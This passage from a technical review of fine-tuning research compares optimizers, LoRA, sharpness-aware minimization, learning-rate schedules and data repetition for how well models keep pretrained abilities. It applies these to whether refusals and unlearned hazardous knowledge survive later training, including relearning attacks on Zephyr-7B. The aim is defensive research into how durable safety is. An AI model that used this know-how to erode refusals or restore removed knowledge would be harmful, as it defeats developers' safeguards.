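With all weights trained, Muon learned less and forgot more, so extra learning can't explain its extra forgetting. Qu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch disrupts pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. In the smaller models, a mismatch lowered the best learning rate and worsened the best result. In Llama 2, the cosine distance between the original and trained weights was 5.6 times as large with Muon as with Adam on maths and 5.9 times on code, where Muon also did worse. On general instructions, where the two optimizers performed equally well, the distance with Muon was 0.65 times that with Adam.

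Muon's larger movement could partly reflect its higher learning rates, which weakens the evidence from distance. The selected rate for Muon was five times Adam's on maths and code, but only two and a half times Adam's on general instructions.

LoRA narrowed the maths gap between Muon and Adam from 4.3 points to 0.1. About half of this came from Muon doing better and half from Adam doing worse. On the smaller Adam-pretrained model, LoRA cut the perplexity gap by 78%, but both optimizers did worse than when they trained all the weights. A smaller gap therefore doesn't always mean that the mismatched optimizer has improved.

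The effect of LoRA also depends on its rank, the number of links it can change in each matrix. On maths, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks but fell behind at high ranks, where LoRA is closer to full fine-tuning. At a fixed learning rate, Adam forgot more as the rank rose. Muon's forgetting fell at first, came close to Adam's at ranks of 32 to 64, and then rose faster than Adam's. Muon did not forget least at the lowest rank, so tighter limits do not always protect old knowledge.

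### Keeping the pretraining optimizer

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also from May 2026, Liu, Wang and Zhang reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. They pretrained versions of GPT-2-small with AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned each on everyday instructions, mathematics and code. For each method, they saved checkpoints from runs at several learning rates and plotted loss on the new task against loss on pretraining text, to show the least forgetting the method could achieve for a given amount of learning. Training all the weights with the pretraining optimizer gave the best trade-off on every task. SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well, but it forgot much more than the other optimizers for the same amount of learning.

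Both papers find that fine-tuning works best with the optimizer used in pretraining. For small models, this holds whether that optimizer was AdamW or Muon. Both also find that AdamW works better than Muon for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, but neither tested a Muon-pretrained model of that size.

Liu and colleagues explain the result through the inputs each weight matrix receives. They approximate forgetting by half the average squared change in the matrix's output on pretraining text, the same quantity as in the 2 × 2 example. In their models, AdamW pretraining led to sparser inputs than Muon pretraining, with more of the signal in a few entries. If no weight changes by more than 0.01, each output can change by at most 0.01 for the sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.02 for the dense input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A limit on the spectral norm allows the same maximum change for both, because both inputs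 have length 1. A per-weight limit like Adam's therefore suits sparse inputs better.

Their theorem makes this precise, but it assumes that such upper limits are close to the actual changes and that pretraining shapes the inputs exactly as the optimizer's norm suggests. Qu and colleagues use a simpler model that learns a single example, so the gradient has only one nonzero singular value and Muon moves in the same direction as SGD. The model therefore can't show what happens when Muon strengthens weak links, which is the main difference between the two optimizers.

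A larger study confirms only half of the rule. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) carried out nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Fine-tuning with AdamW was consistently better for models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon. The detailed comparison used models of 60 million parameters and school maths problems.

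Li and colleagues also found that, with enough pretraining data, Muon-pretrained models had a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting than AdamW-pretrained ones, whichever optimizer was used for fine-tuning. On one maths dataset, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. Changing the fine-tuning optimizer may therefore help little if the model was pretrained with Muon. For an AdamW-pretrained model, all three studies support staying with AdamW when training all the weights.

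### The edge of stability under Muon

The edge of stability has to be defined differently for Muon, because ordinary sharpness measures directions by Euclidean length. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness as the largest curvature over directions of size 1 in the optimizer's own norm. In their experiments, this sharpness rose during training and then oscillated around or above 2 divided by the learning rate. For Muon, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient, they also divide the sharpness by the sum of the gradient's singular values.

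In September 2026, Chen and colleagues examined how far this picture holds for language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly using Muon without momentum. Two parts of it held. Generalized sharpness approached 2 divided by the learning rate in the 130-million-parameter runs, and the average curvature along the actual updates settled near the limit where the expected change in loss from one step is zero, though the loss kept falling over longer periods.

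At the stability limit of plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss in one weight, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. Under Muon, these effects did not coincide. The curvature along the updates was much lower than the generalized sharpness, and successive updates were nearly at right angles, with a median cosine between −0.05 and −0.03 (exact reversal would give −1). With momentum, the median cosine was 0.71, so updates mostly continued in the same direction, but the curvature along them still stayed near its limit.

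An example from Chen and colleagues shows how this is possible. They describe two gradients of a quadratic loss. Divided by the learning rate, the singular values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for the first gradient and 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for the second. A Muon step subtracts 1 from each value. All three values become negative for the first gradient, so the next update reverses completely. Only one becomes negative for the second, so the next update has a cosine of 1/3 with the last. The curvature along the update depends only on the sum of the values before the step, which is 2.4 for both gradients.

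The usual limit on the learning rate may not be a single threshold. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) proves that for norms other than Euclidean-type ones, some starting points can converge at learning rates where others diverge. In a two-weight example, the first threshold is 4/3, but about a third of the starting directions examined still converge at rates between 4/3 and 2. The proofs assume a smooth norm, and Muon's spectral norm is not smooth, so they are only suggestive for Muon.

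How much a flat solution can protect a behaviour from further training depends on the norm in which it is flat. Training with Muon at the edge of stability limits curvature for updates that are small in spectral norm, but a later run with Adam may make updates that are large in that norm. Suppose Adam changes every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 0.00002. If the change has rank one, its spectral norm is 0.082. A Muon update of the same Euclidean length spreads the change equally over 4,096 singular directions, so its spectral norm is only 0.0013. The bound on damage grows with the square of the spectral norm, so it is 4,096 times as high for the Adam update. This could help explain why Adam can be a poor match for Muon-pretrained models, but none of these experiments tested it.

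### What LoRA limits

With LoRA, each original matrix W becomes W + cBA, where c is a fixed scale and A and B are the thin trained matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to about 65,500. The change cBA is then a sum of at most eight parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction.

LoRA does not limit how strong those links become. Doubling both A and B quadruples the change, and a high learning rate can make it large at any rank. LoRA also does not keep the change away from the directions a behaviour depends on. In the 2 × 2 example, Adam's update has rank 1 but does the most damage to a behaviour with inputs along (1, 1). If a behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions, as Springer and colleagues suggest for refusals, even a low-rank change could remove it.

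It is also unclear whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both have learned the same amount. Biderman and colleagues concluded in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA trades some learning for less forgetting. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they compared the methods only at the learning rate that gave each its best maths score. But when they compared all the learning rates, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer had produced a checkpoint that learned at least as much and forgot less. Higher LoRA ranks also generally gave a better trade-off, so limiting the rank did not itself seem to protect old knowledge.

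In the Llama 2 results of Qu and colleagues, LoRA with Adam caused 0.9 points less forgetting than full fine-tuning but scored 2 points lower on maths. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have given the same result. LoRA still saves memory, and it makes Muon a reasonable choice for models pretrained with Adam. But before crediting LoRA with preserving a behaviour, a developer should compare it at matched loss with full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

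### Evidence from refusals

All the comparisons of Muon and AdamW described here measured losses or capabilities, not refusals. The 7-billion-parameter experiments also started from base models, which had no safety training to lose. The optimizer can affect how long unlearning lasts, but we can't infer from this which optimizer best preserves refusals.

The evidence about LoRA is more direct. Whether it preserves refusals depends on the model, as Springer and colleagues showed. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same LoRA settings on several harmless datasets. One left the harmfulness score almost unchanged, at 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. Harmfulness rose after training on harmless requests that the model had initially tended to refuse. Developers can check for this risk by measuring how often the model refuses the new data before training. LoRA's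 protection can also weaken as the amount of new data grows.

Results on general forgetting may not carry over to refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals, although its evidence comes from training on harmful data. The advice to keep the same optimizer is also harder to apply to chat models. If a developer pretrained a model with Muon and then used AdamW to teach it to refuse, "the same optimizer" could mean either one. The experiments on base models can't show which would preserve more refusals.

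## Preparing a base model that forgets less

As well as choosing gentle settings for a later run, developers can try to make the model less sensitive to further training before that run starts. Several studies have tried to lower curvature during pretraining so that the base model forgets less during fine-tuning. In these studies, pretraining is the installing stage, fine-tuning is the later run, and the pretraining loss or a set of general tests replaces the behaviour loss.

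### Catastrophic overtraining

More pretraining can improve a base model but make the fine-tuned model worse. Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH at the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

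Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving until the run ended at about 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on tests of reasoning and question answering. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. When the researchers instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, but the models lost more of their older abilities.

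A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The smaller model's decline began at roughly 2,300 tokens per parameter. Larger models may therefore decline only after much longer pretraining, but this can't be confirmed from the experiment.

The public checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Jacob Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate from the same peak to zero in every run. Adding random noise to the weights, or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, raised the prediction error on web text more in models that had seen more tokens. Fine-tuning moved the weights about equally far however long pretraining had lasted, so the extra damage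 came from greater sensitivity to weight changes. A lower fine-tuning learning rate could postpone this damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

They explain the effect with a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². It also makes the network more sensitive to noise in the weights, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, this increase is 2σ. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss of the noisy network by 9 − 6 = 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 2 − 1 = 1. The weak features learned last therefore improve the base model but increase its loss overall once something disturbs the weights.

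### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining mainly to how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which raises the edge-of-stability limit and lets sharpness grow. The researchers estimated sharpness in public checkpoints of five models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

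When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for a fixed number of steps at high learning rates, forgetting and feature drift both jumped at the same point in pretraining. The researchers say they "technically cannot claim causality", because much of the evidence is correlational. For example, developers often switch to higher-quality data at about the time the decay starts, and this could also affect forgetting.

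Learning rate decay alone doesn't easily explain the results of Jacob Springer and colleagues, whose small models became more sensitive with more tokens even though the learning rate always decayed to zero from the same peak. The two accounts may still be compatible, because the cosine schedule they used stretches the decay over the whole run. The model trained on 128 billion tokens therefore saw 32 times as many tokens at low learning rates as the one trained on 4 billion. Near a learning rate of zero, the edge of stability hardly limits sharpness, so the final sharpness may depend on how long the model trains there.

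### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains for flatness directly. It looks for weights θ that minimize the highest loss L within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ.
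2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to θ and update it with the second gradient, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.

Each step needs two gradient computations, so SAM takes about twice as much computing as ordinary training.

To first order, the second gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of L. This is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM penalizes steep regions of the loss. Finite steps create a similar penalty in gradient descent, but with SAM the developer sets the penalty's strength through ρ instead of the learning rate.

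The earlier model with loss ½(ab − 1)² and sharpness a² + b² shows how this leads to flatter solutions. Suppose a is 3 and noise keeps moving b back and forth across 0.33, where the fit is perfect. The table gives the slope in a on each side of that point, with ρ = 0.05.

| b | Ordinary slope in a | SAM slope in a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.158 |
| 0.27 | −0.053 | −0.076 |
| Sum | 0.027 | 0.082 |

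Each update subtracts the learning rate times the slope. Over one visit to each side, both methods shrink a, which makes the solution flatter, but SAM does so about three times as fast.

### Flatter pretraining in small models

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW in models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They set SAM's ρ to 0.05 and tuned the pretraining learning rate only for AdamW, which favours AdamW. They then fine-tuned the models on code, school maths, advanced maths, general instructions and music. They tried many fine-tuning learning rates so that they could compare how much the pretraining loss rose in models that had reached the same loss on the new task.

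The largest reported reduction in forgetting was for a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a code dataset. At equal fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the model pretrained with AdamW and about 0.1 in the one pretrained with SAM, or 80% less. The smallest gains were on the Tülu-3 instructions, perhaps because this dataset resembles the pretraining text. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. At the same number of tokens per parameter, it was larger in the two bigger models than in the smallest.

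Watts and colleagues found that 60-million-parameter models pretrained with SAM forgot less than those pretrained with AdamW, even when both had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. This suggests that SAM doesn't help only by slowing learning, as stopping pretraining early would. On three of the five datasets, AdamW models began to forget more as their loss before fine-tuning approached 3.43, while SAM models kept improving. SAM also helped when combined with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalizes changes to important weights during fine-tuning.

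Two changes to the learning rate reduced forgetting without extra computation. In 60-million-parameter models, raising the peak pretraining rate consistently improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, up to the highest rate tested, 0.003, which is ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Shortening the final decay also helped. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest decay tested, gave the least forgetting for the same amount of learning.

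Because the learning-rate decay seemed to matter so much, the researchers also tried using AdamW for most of pretraining and SAM only for the last 10%, during the decay. This kept much of the benefit of using SAM throughout, but increased compute by about 10% instead of 100%. An earlier workshop paper by Watts and colleagues calls the recipe Sharpness-Aware Warmup-stable Decay.

### A test on a billion-parameter model

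To test this recipe at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B trained on 4 trillion tokens. In a mid-training stage, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM. SAM doubled the compute for this stage only, so it added little more than 1% to the total training compute. On ten general tests, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 and the SAM model 42.9.

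They then fine-tuned both models to similar losses on each new task and measured how far the average fell below 43.2. Using 43.2 as the reference for both models slightly favours AdamW. After training on MetaMath, a set of maths problems, the SAM model's average fell 31% less than the AdamW model's. It fell 22% less after StackMathQA and 35% less after Tülu-3. In the small models, SAM had helped least on Tülu-3, so the ranking of datasets by benefit did not carry over.

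The paper's results section says that SAM helped on all four datasets, but its conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile, the music dataset. The appendix plots the results without giving a number, so it doesn't settle the question. The paper also lists only one random seed for mid-training, so it is hard to tell how much the percentages would vary between runs.

SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in four bits to save memory. Quantization cut the average score by 4.3 points for the AdamW model and 2.6 for the SAM model, a 40% smaller drop. But about four fifths of that difference comes from one test, GSM8K school maths, where the quantized AdamW model scored 21.6 and the quantized SAM model 35.2. Across the other nine tests, the drop was only about 17% smaller with SAM.

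### How well curvature explains the benefit

The case for flatter pretraining relies on the quadratic estimate of damage. Watts and colleagues checked it on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder, using the actual weight change from each run. The estimate was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low or pretraining had been short, but it increasingly overstated the damage as either grew. It was more accurate for models pretrained with SAM or with high peak learning rates than for ordinary AdamW models.

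Both SAM and higher peak rates also lowered the directional curvature along the fine-tuning change, as the explanation requires. The researchers conclude that the models forgot less because they were flatter, rather than because fine-tuning moved them less. However, fine-tuning took each model in its own direction, so the measurement depends on both the base model and its fine-tuning run. The estimate is also loosest for AdamW models with long pretraining. SAM showed its largest benefit over these models, and the estimate would probably exaggerate that benefit.

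Jacob Springer and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. In their 30-million-parameter models, large changes to the weights raised the pretraining loss well above the quadratic estimate, whether the changes came from noise or from fine-tuning on news articles. The two studies used different models, pretraining data and fine-tuning tasks. A forecaster therefore can't treat the estimate as a reliable upper limit or correct it by a fixed factor.

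### Pretraining without decay

If a shorter learning-rate decay reduces forgetting, removing the decay might reduce forgetting further. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a learning rate held constant after warm-up with several decaying schedules. They fine-tuned each model on Tülu-3 and averaged its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. For models that had also gone through mid-training, the average included tests of maths, reading and reasoning. The table compares the models trained without decay with the best result from any decaying schedule.

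| Model | Training before fine-tuning (tokens) | Difference in loss before fine-tuning | Difference in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 350 billion | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | 500 billion | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 350 billion, then 150 billion of mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B | 500 billion, then 225 billion of mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B | 2 trillion, then 500 billion of mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

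The models without decay had a higher loss before fine-tuning in every case and a better average score afterwards. Yano and colleagues added up the curvature in all directions for the 1B models and found that the total was two to three times as high after decay. Across the 1B schedules, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. With only seven schedules, though, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

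These scores reflect both what a model learned and what it kept, so they don't measure forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. For example, the 8B model with mid-training and no decay was fine-tuned at a selected learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the runner-up's. It scored higher than the runner-up on school maths (54.7 against 47.3) but lower on instruction following (64.1 against 69.7). It may have kept more of its maths ability because fine-tuning changed it less.

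### What a more durable model costs

In all these comparisons, the base model that forgot least during further training did not have the lowest pretraining loss. A developer who chooses the learning rate, decay and optimizer by that loss alone will therefore tend to choose a model that forgets more. But a higher pretraining loss is a drawback, especially if people will mostly use the model without training it further.

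Whether raising the peak learning rate is worthwhile depends on how much damage later fine-tuning will do. A model that starts with a pretraining loss 0.127 higher ends with the lower loss only if fine-tuning would have raised the alternative's loss by at least 0.127 more. Gentle fine-tuning may never do that much damage. SAM during mid-training looks like a better option, since at the billion-parameter scale it lowered general test scores by 0.3 points and needed a little extra computing. It is also easier to adopt because it can start from a finished checkpoint, whereas raising the peak learning rate requires a new pretraining run.

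### Whether refusals would benefit

These four studies show that some base models keep more of their capabilities through fine-tuning, but none of them measured refusals, which developers add after pretraining. The benefit would extend to refusals only if several further assumptions held.

For pretraining with SAM to help preserve refusals, flattening the pretraining loss would have to flatten the refusal loss too, at least in the directions that later training moves the weights. This is uncertain, because Kalra and colleagues found in OLMo-2 7B that different losses can have very different curvature at the same weights. Pretraining text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so SAM would do little to flatten the refusal loss directly.

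The flatness would also have to last through safety training, which moves the weights and usually ends with its own learning-rate decay. If decay sharpens a model in post-training as it seems to in pretraining, safety training could undo some of the preparation.

Whoever trains the model next would also have to avoid using up the extra tolerance by raising the learning rate. In the first 1B comparison by Yano and colleagues, the model without decay did best at a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0003, while every decayed model did best at 0.0001. If the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate, the higher rate makes the squared distance nine times as large, which would outweigh a two- to threefold reduction in curvature.

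A durable base model might even make refusals less secure. Before safety training, a base model tends to continue whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. If flatter pretraining makes this tendency harder to remove, safety training might only suppress it, and further training could bring it back more easily.

A direct test would be to give the two OLMo-2-1B models the same safety training until their refusal losses match, fine-tune both on the same harmless data until their losses on that data match, and then compare their attack success rates. Ideally, the safety training would also include preference training and reinforcement learning, which Watts and colleagues leave to future work.

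## Installing a behaviour so that it lasts

How a developer installs a behaviour can affect whether it survives a later run, even if every test at hand-off, the point where the installing stage ends, gives the same result. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, demonstrated this for mathematical reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. This model already solves 94.7% of a held-out set of 221 competition problems when it reasons before answering. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems, which taught it almost nothing new, so any later difference between versions had to come from how the training presented the solutions. Three versions each received 140 updates of 32 examples at the same learning rate:

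- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model worked through the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but almost always with a new correct solution.

Each version then went through further training runs on unrelated data. The mildest run was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the learning rate used for the reasoning training. Two stress tests used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate. One trained on some of the same instructions, and the other on short puzzles with only the answers as targets. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved.

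| Model | At hand-off | After one pass of instructions | After instructions at triple rate | After bare answers at triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no reasoning training | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. A copy of the drilled model saved after about three passes lost little, at most 2.4 points in either stress test. In two other models, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen and Nemotron 3 Nano, three passes were enough to cause damage in one of the tests.

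These scores come from tests in which Sheikh opened the model's reasoning section for it. Without this opening, none of the models reasoned before answering after the instruction stress test, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models scored only 9.7 points apart, because both had stopped reasoning. Opening the reasoning section widened the gap to 35.4 points.

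Developers do use this kind of repetition. Two well-known recipes for teaching reasoning, s1 and LIMO, train on a thousand or fewer solutions, repeating them 5 and 15 times respectively. Those solutions come from stronger models, so Sheikh repeated the experiment with solutions written by gpt-oss-120b. The drilled model again matched the others at hand-off, then fell to 33.7% and 1.1% in the two stress tests.

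The drilled model lost more points than the once-trained model in the instruction stress test with all four sets of drilled problems, but the difference ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. A forecaster could have ranked the two recipes correctly without being able to predict the size of the loss.

### The same training time in larger steps

Sixty updates at the normal learning rate and twenty at triple that rate amount to the same training time, measured as learning rate times number of updates, so gradient flow predicts the same damage from both. On the instruction data, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained model at the normal rate and 36.2 points more at the triple rate.

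At the normal learning rate, most of the damage came early. The extra loss was 12.6 points after 20 updates and 9.6 points after the full pass of 267. At triple that rate, it grew from 36.2 points after 20 updates to 55.2 after 60. The learning rate therefore mattered more than the length of the run, as it did in the experiments on refusals in Llama 2. But Sheikh compared the runs at equal training time, not at equal loss in the later run, so the run with the higher learning rate may also have learned more from the instructions.

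### Over-confidence and sensitivity

Repetition made the drilled model over-confident. Sheikh measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by the base model. Each token's probability fell by about 10% on average under the drilled model but barely changed under the once-trained and fresh-solution models. Most of the drop came from positions where the drilled model still ranked the base model's top token first but gave it too much probability.

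Sheikh tested whether over-confidence causes the fragility by producing over-confidence without repetition. Another model was trained like the once-trained one, but on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. By the same measure, it moved three quarters as far from the base model as the drilled model had. In both stress tests, its loss stayed within two points of the once-trained model's. Over-confidence alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, although the damage could begin at a level of over-confidence between this model's and the drilled model's. In an exploratory experiment on an arithmetic task, a drilled model that had moved very little by this measure still lost 27.1 points.

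Another possible explanation is that repetition makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Sheikh suggests this but does not test it, though one of the paper's measurements fits it. After two updates of the instruction stress test, the drilled model's own earlier solutions had become 0.067 nats per token less likely (a nat is a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.0005 for the once-trained model. Both models had fitted the instructions about equally well by then, so this is close to a matched-loss comparison.

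This measurement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model at hand-off, and the Fisher matrix gives its curvature. If both models' weights had moved equally far, the drilled model's directional curvature would be about 130 times as high as the other model's. We don't have the distances, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from curvature.

### Recovery, and skills the model did not have

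The instruction stress test mostly suppressed the drilled model's ability to reason rather than erasing it. One update of reasoning training on new problems then raised the model's score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, raised it to 93.9%. Twenty updates on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, worked about as well. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered only 41% of its extra loss. All of these runs used LoRA, and recovery might be harder after full fine-tuning.

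Fresh solutions did not protect a skill that was new to the model. Sheikh taught the base model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limit of 2,048 tokens, which it could almost never do before training. In this experiment, repetition mainly made the model learn less. At hand-off, the drilled model solved 37.9% of the test problems, the fresh-solution model about 58% and the once-trained model 66.3%. Sixty updates on instructions at the normal rate then removed 30% of what the drilled model had learned, 33% of what the fresh-solution model had learned and 23% of what the once-trained model had learned.

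These experiments, which did not test refusals, suggest one reason why stock refusals were less durable than request-specific ones in the comparison by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues. Training a model on the same apology thousands of times is much like the drilling in these experiments. The analogy is closest if the base model can already refuse and safety training only makes it refuse more often.

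### Introducing the data during pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found another difference that is not visible at hand-off. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on web text, and for some models they mixed in part of the music text later used for post-training, up to one full pass. They then post-trained the models on the music text until the held-out loss stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry text.

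The amount of music text mixed in early hardly affected the models' loss on it at hand-off, but after the chemistry training, the models that had seen more of it early had a lower loss on it. The researchers found the same benefit in three other combinations of datasets, two of which used instructions as the post-training data, and a similar benefit in models with a billion parameters. They measured losses rather than outputs, so the results don't show how often a model would still follow instructions.

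Models that saw music text early also saw more of it in total. To remove this advantage, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass over the music text and varied how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of it to pretraining made the models worse before the chemistry training but better after it. The best share is unclear, because the paper says both that the loss after chemistry training falls consistently as the share grows and that the best split lies between the extremes.

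They explain the benefit with a linear network in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, as in the earlier examples. If both weights are zero, each has a slope of zero, so a feature that is missing after pretraining can't appear during post-training. Without separate features for music, the model has to learn about music by changing features that other tasks also use, and the chemistry training overwrites them. Early exposure creates those separate features. The chemistry text doesn't activate them, so their slope is zero during the later run and they don't change.

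A small amount of data mixed into pretraining can be enough for a model to learn a feature. If a feature has strength 10 in the music data, a pretraining mix with 5% music data gives it an effective strength of 0.5, and the model learns it during pretraining if 0.5 is above the threshold at which features begin to form.

This kind of protection works even if the behaviour loss curves steeply along the music features, because the later run never moves the model in that direction. But it assumes that the later run's loss has exactly zero slope along those features. With Adam, even a tiny slope can produce a full-sized step if it is steady.

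### Replay during the installing stage

Replay means mixing data from an earlier stage into the current one. Feng and colleagues mixed 1% of general web text into post-training. In the 135-million-parameter models, this made the post-trained ability last longer, on top of the benefit of early exposure. This result agrees with the Pythia-70M experiment on mixing in pretraining data. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also made the ability last longer in these models. In the billion-parameter models, replay did less to preserve the post-trained ability but still helped preserve general performance.

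Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can strengthen the new behaviour rather than weaken it. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target task. With the best amount of replay, the models did as well on that task as ordinarily fine-tuned models would with up to 1.87 times as much target data. In fine-tuning runs with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%.

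Kotha and Liang tested their models only at the end of fine-tuning, so their results show how replay affects performance at that point, not whether the behaviour survives further training. Replay helped less when the target data had already appeared in pretraining. In their code experiments, it stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had been moved into pretraining.

### Unlearning as a test of flatness

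If flatness makes a behaviour durable, using SAM in the installing stage should help. The most direct evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The behaviour to preserve is the absence of that knowledge. Researchers often test whether it lasts by relearning, which means briefly retraining the model on a little of the removed material. This is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains directly against the behaviour.

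In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta. Their basic method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to disfavour text containing this knowledge. They added SAM or another smoothing method to the part of the loss that removes knowledge. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed material, where guessing gives 25%. The two relearning tests showed the model the same total number of examples, either as three passes over a small sample or as one pass over a sample three times as large.

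| Unlearning method | Before relearning | Small sample, three passes | Larger sample, one pass | General knowledge before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| With SAM | 26% | 41% | 55% | 42% |
| With random noise in the weights | 26% | 58% | 59% | 41% |
| With a penalty on curvature | 25% | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| With a penalty on the gradient | 27% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
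| With weight averaging | 26% | 57% | 60% | 46% |

SAM gave the best protection in both tests, but it helped much more against repeated passes over the small sample (22 points) than against the larger sample (8 points). The protection from a flatter model therefore seems to depend on the data used in later training. Fan and colleagues also retrained the models on news articles, school maths and film reviews, which is closer to ordinary further training. In each case, more of the unlearning survived when it had been done with SAM.

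However, the researchers inferred flatness from plots instead of measuring sharpness. They plotted the loss on the removed material as the weights moved along two random directions, and the surface looked smoother with SAM. The curvature along a random direction is usually close to the average over billions of directions, so a few steep directions that relearning might follow can be invisible in such a plot.

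SAM also flattens the loss only for the weights it perturbs. Another unlearning method, which changes just three of the model's layers, was less durable than NPO even when both used SAM. The researchers think this is because relearning can change every layer.

### Coarser optimizers

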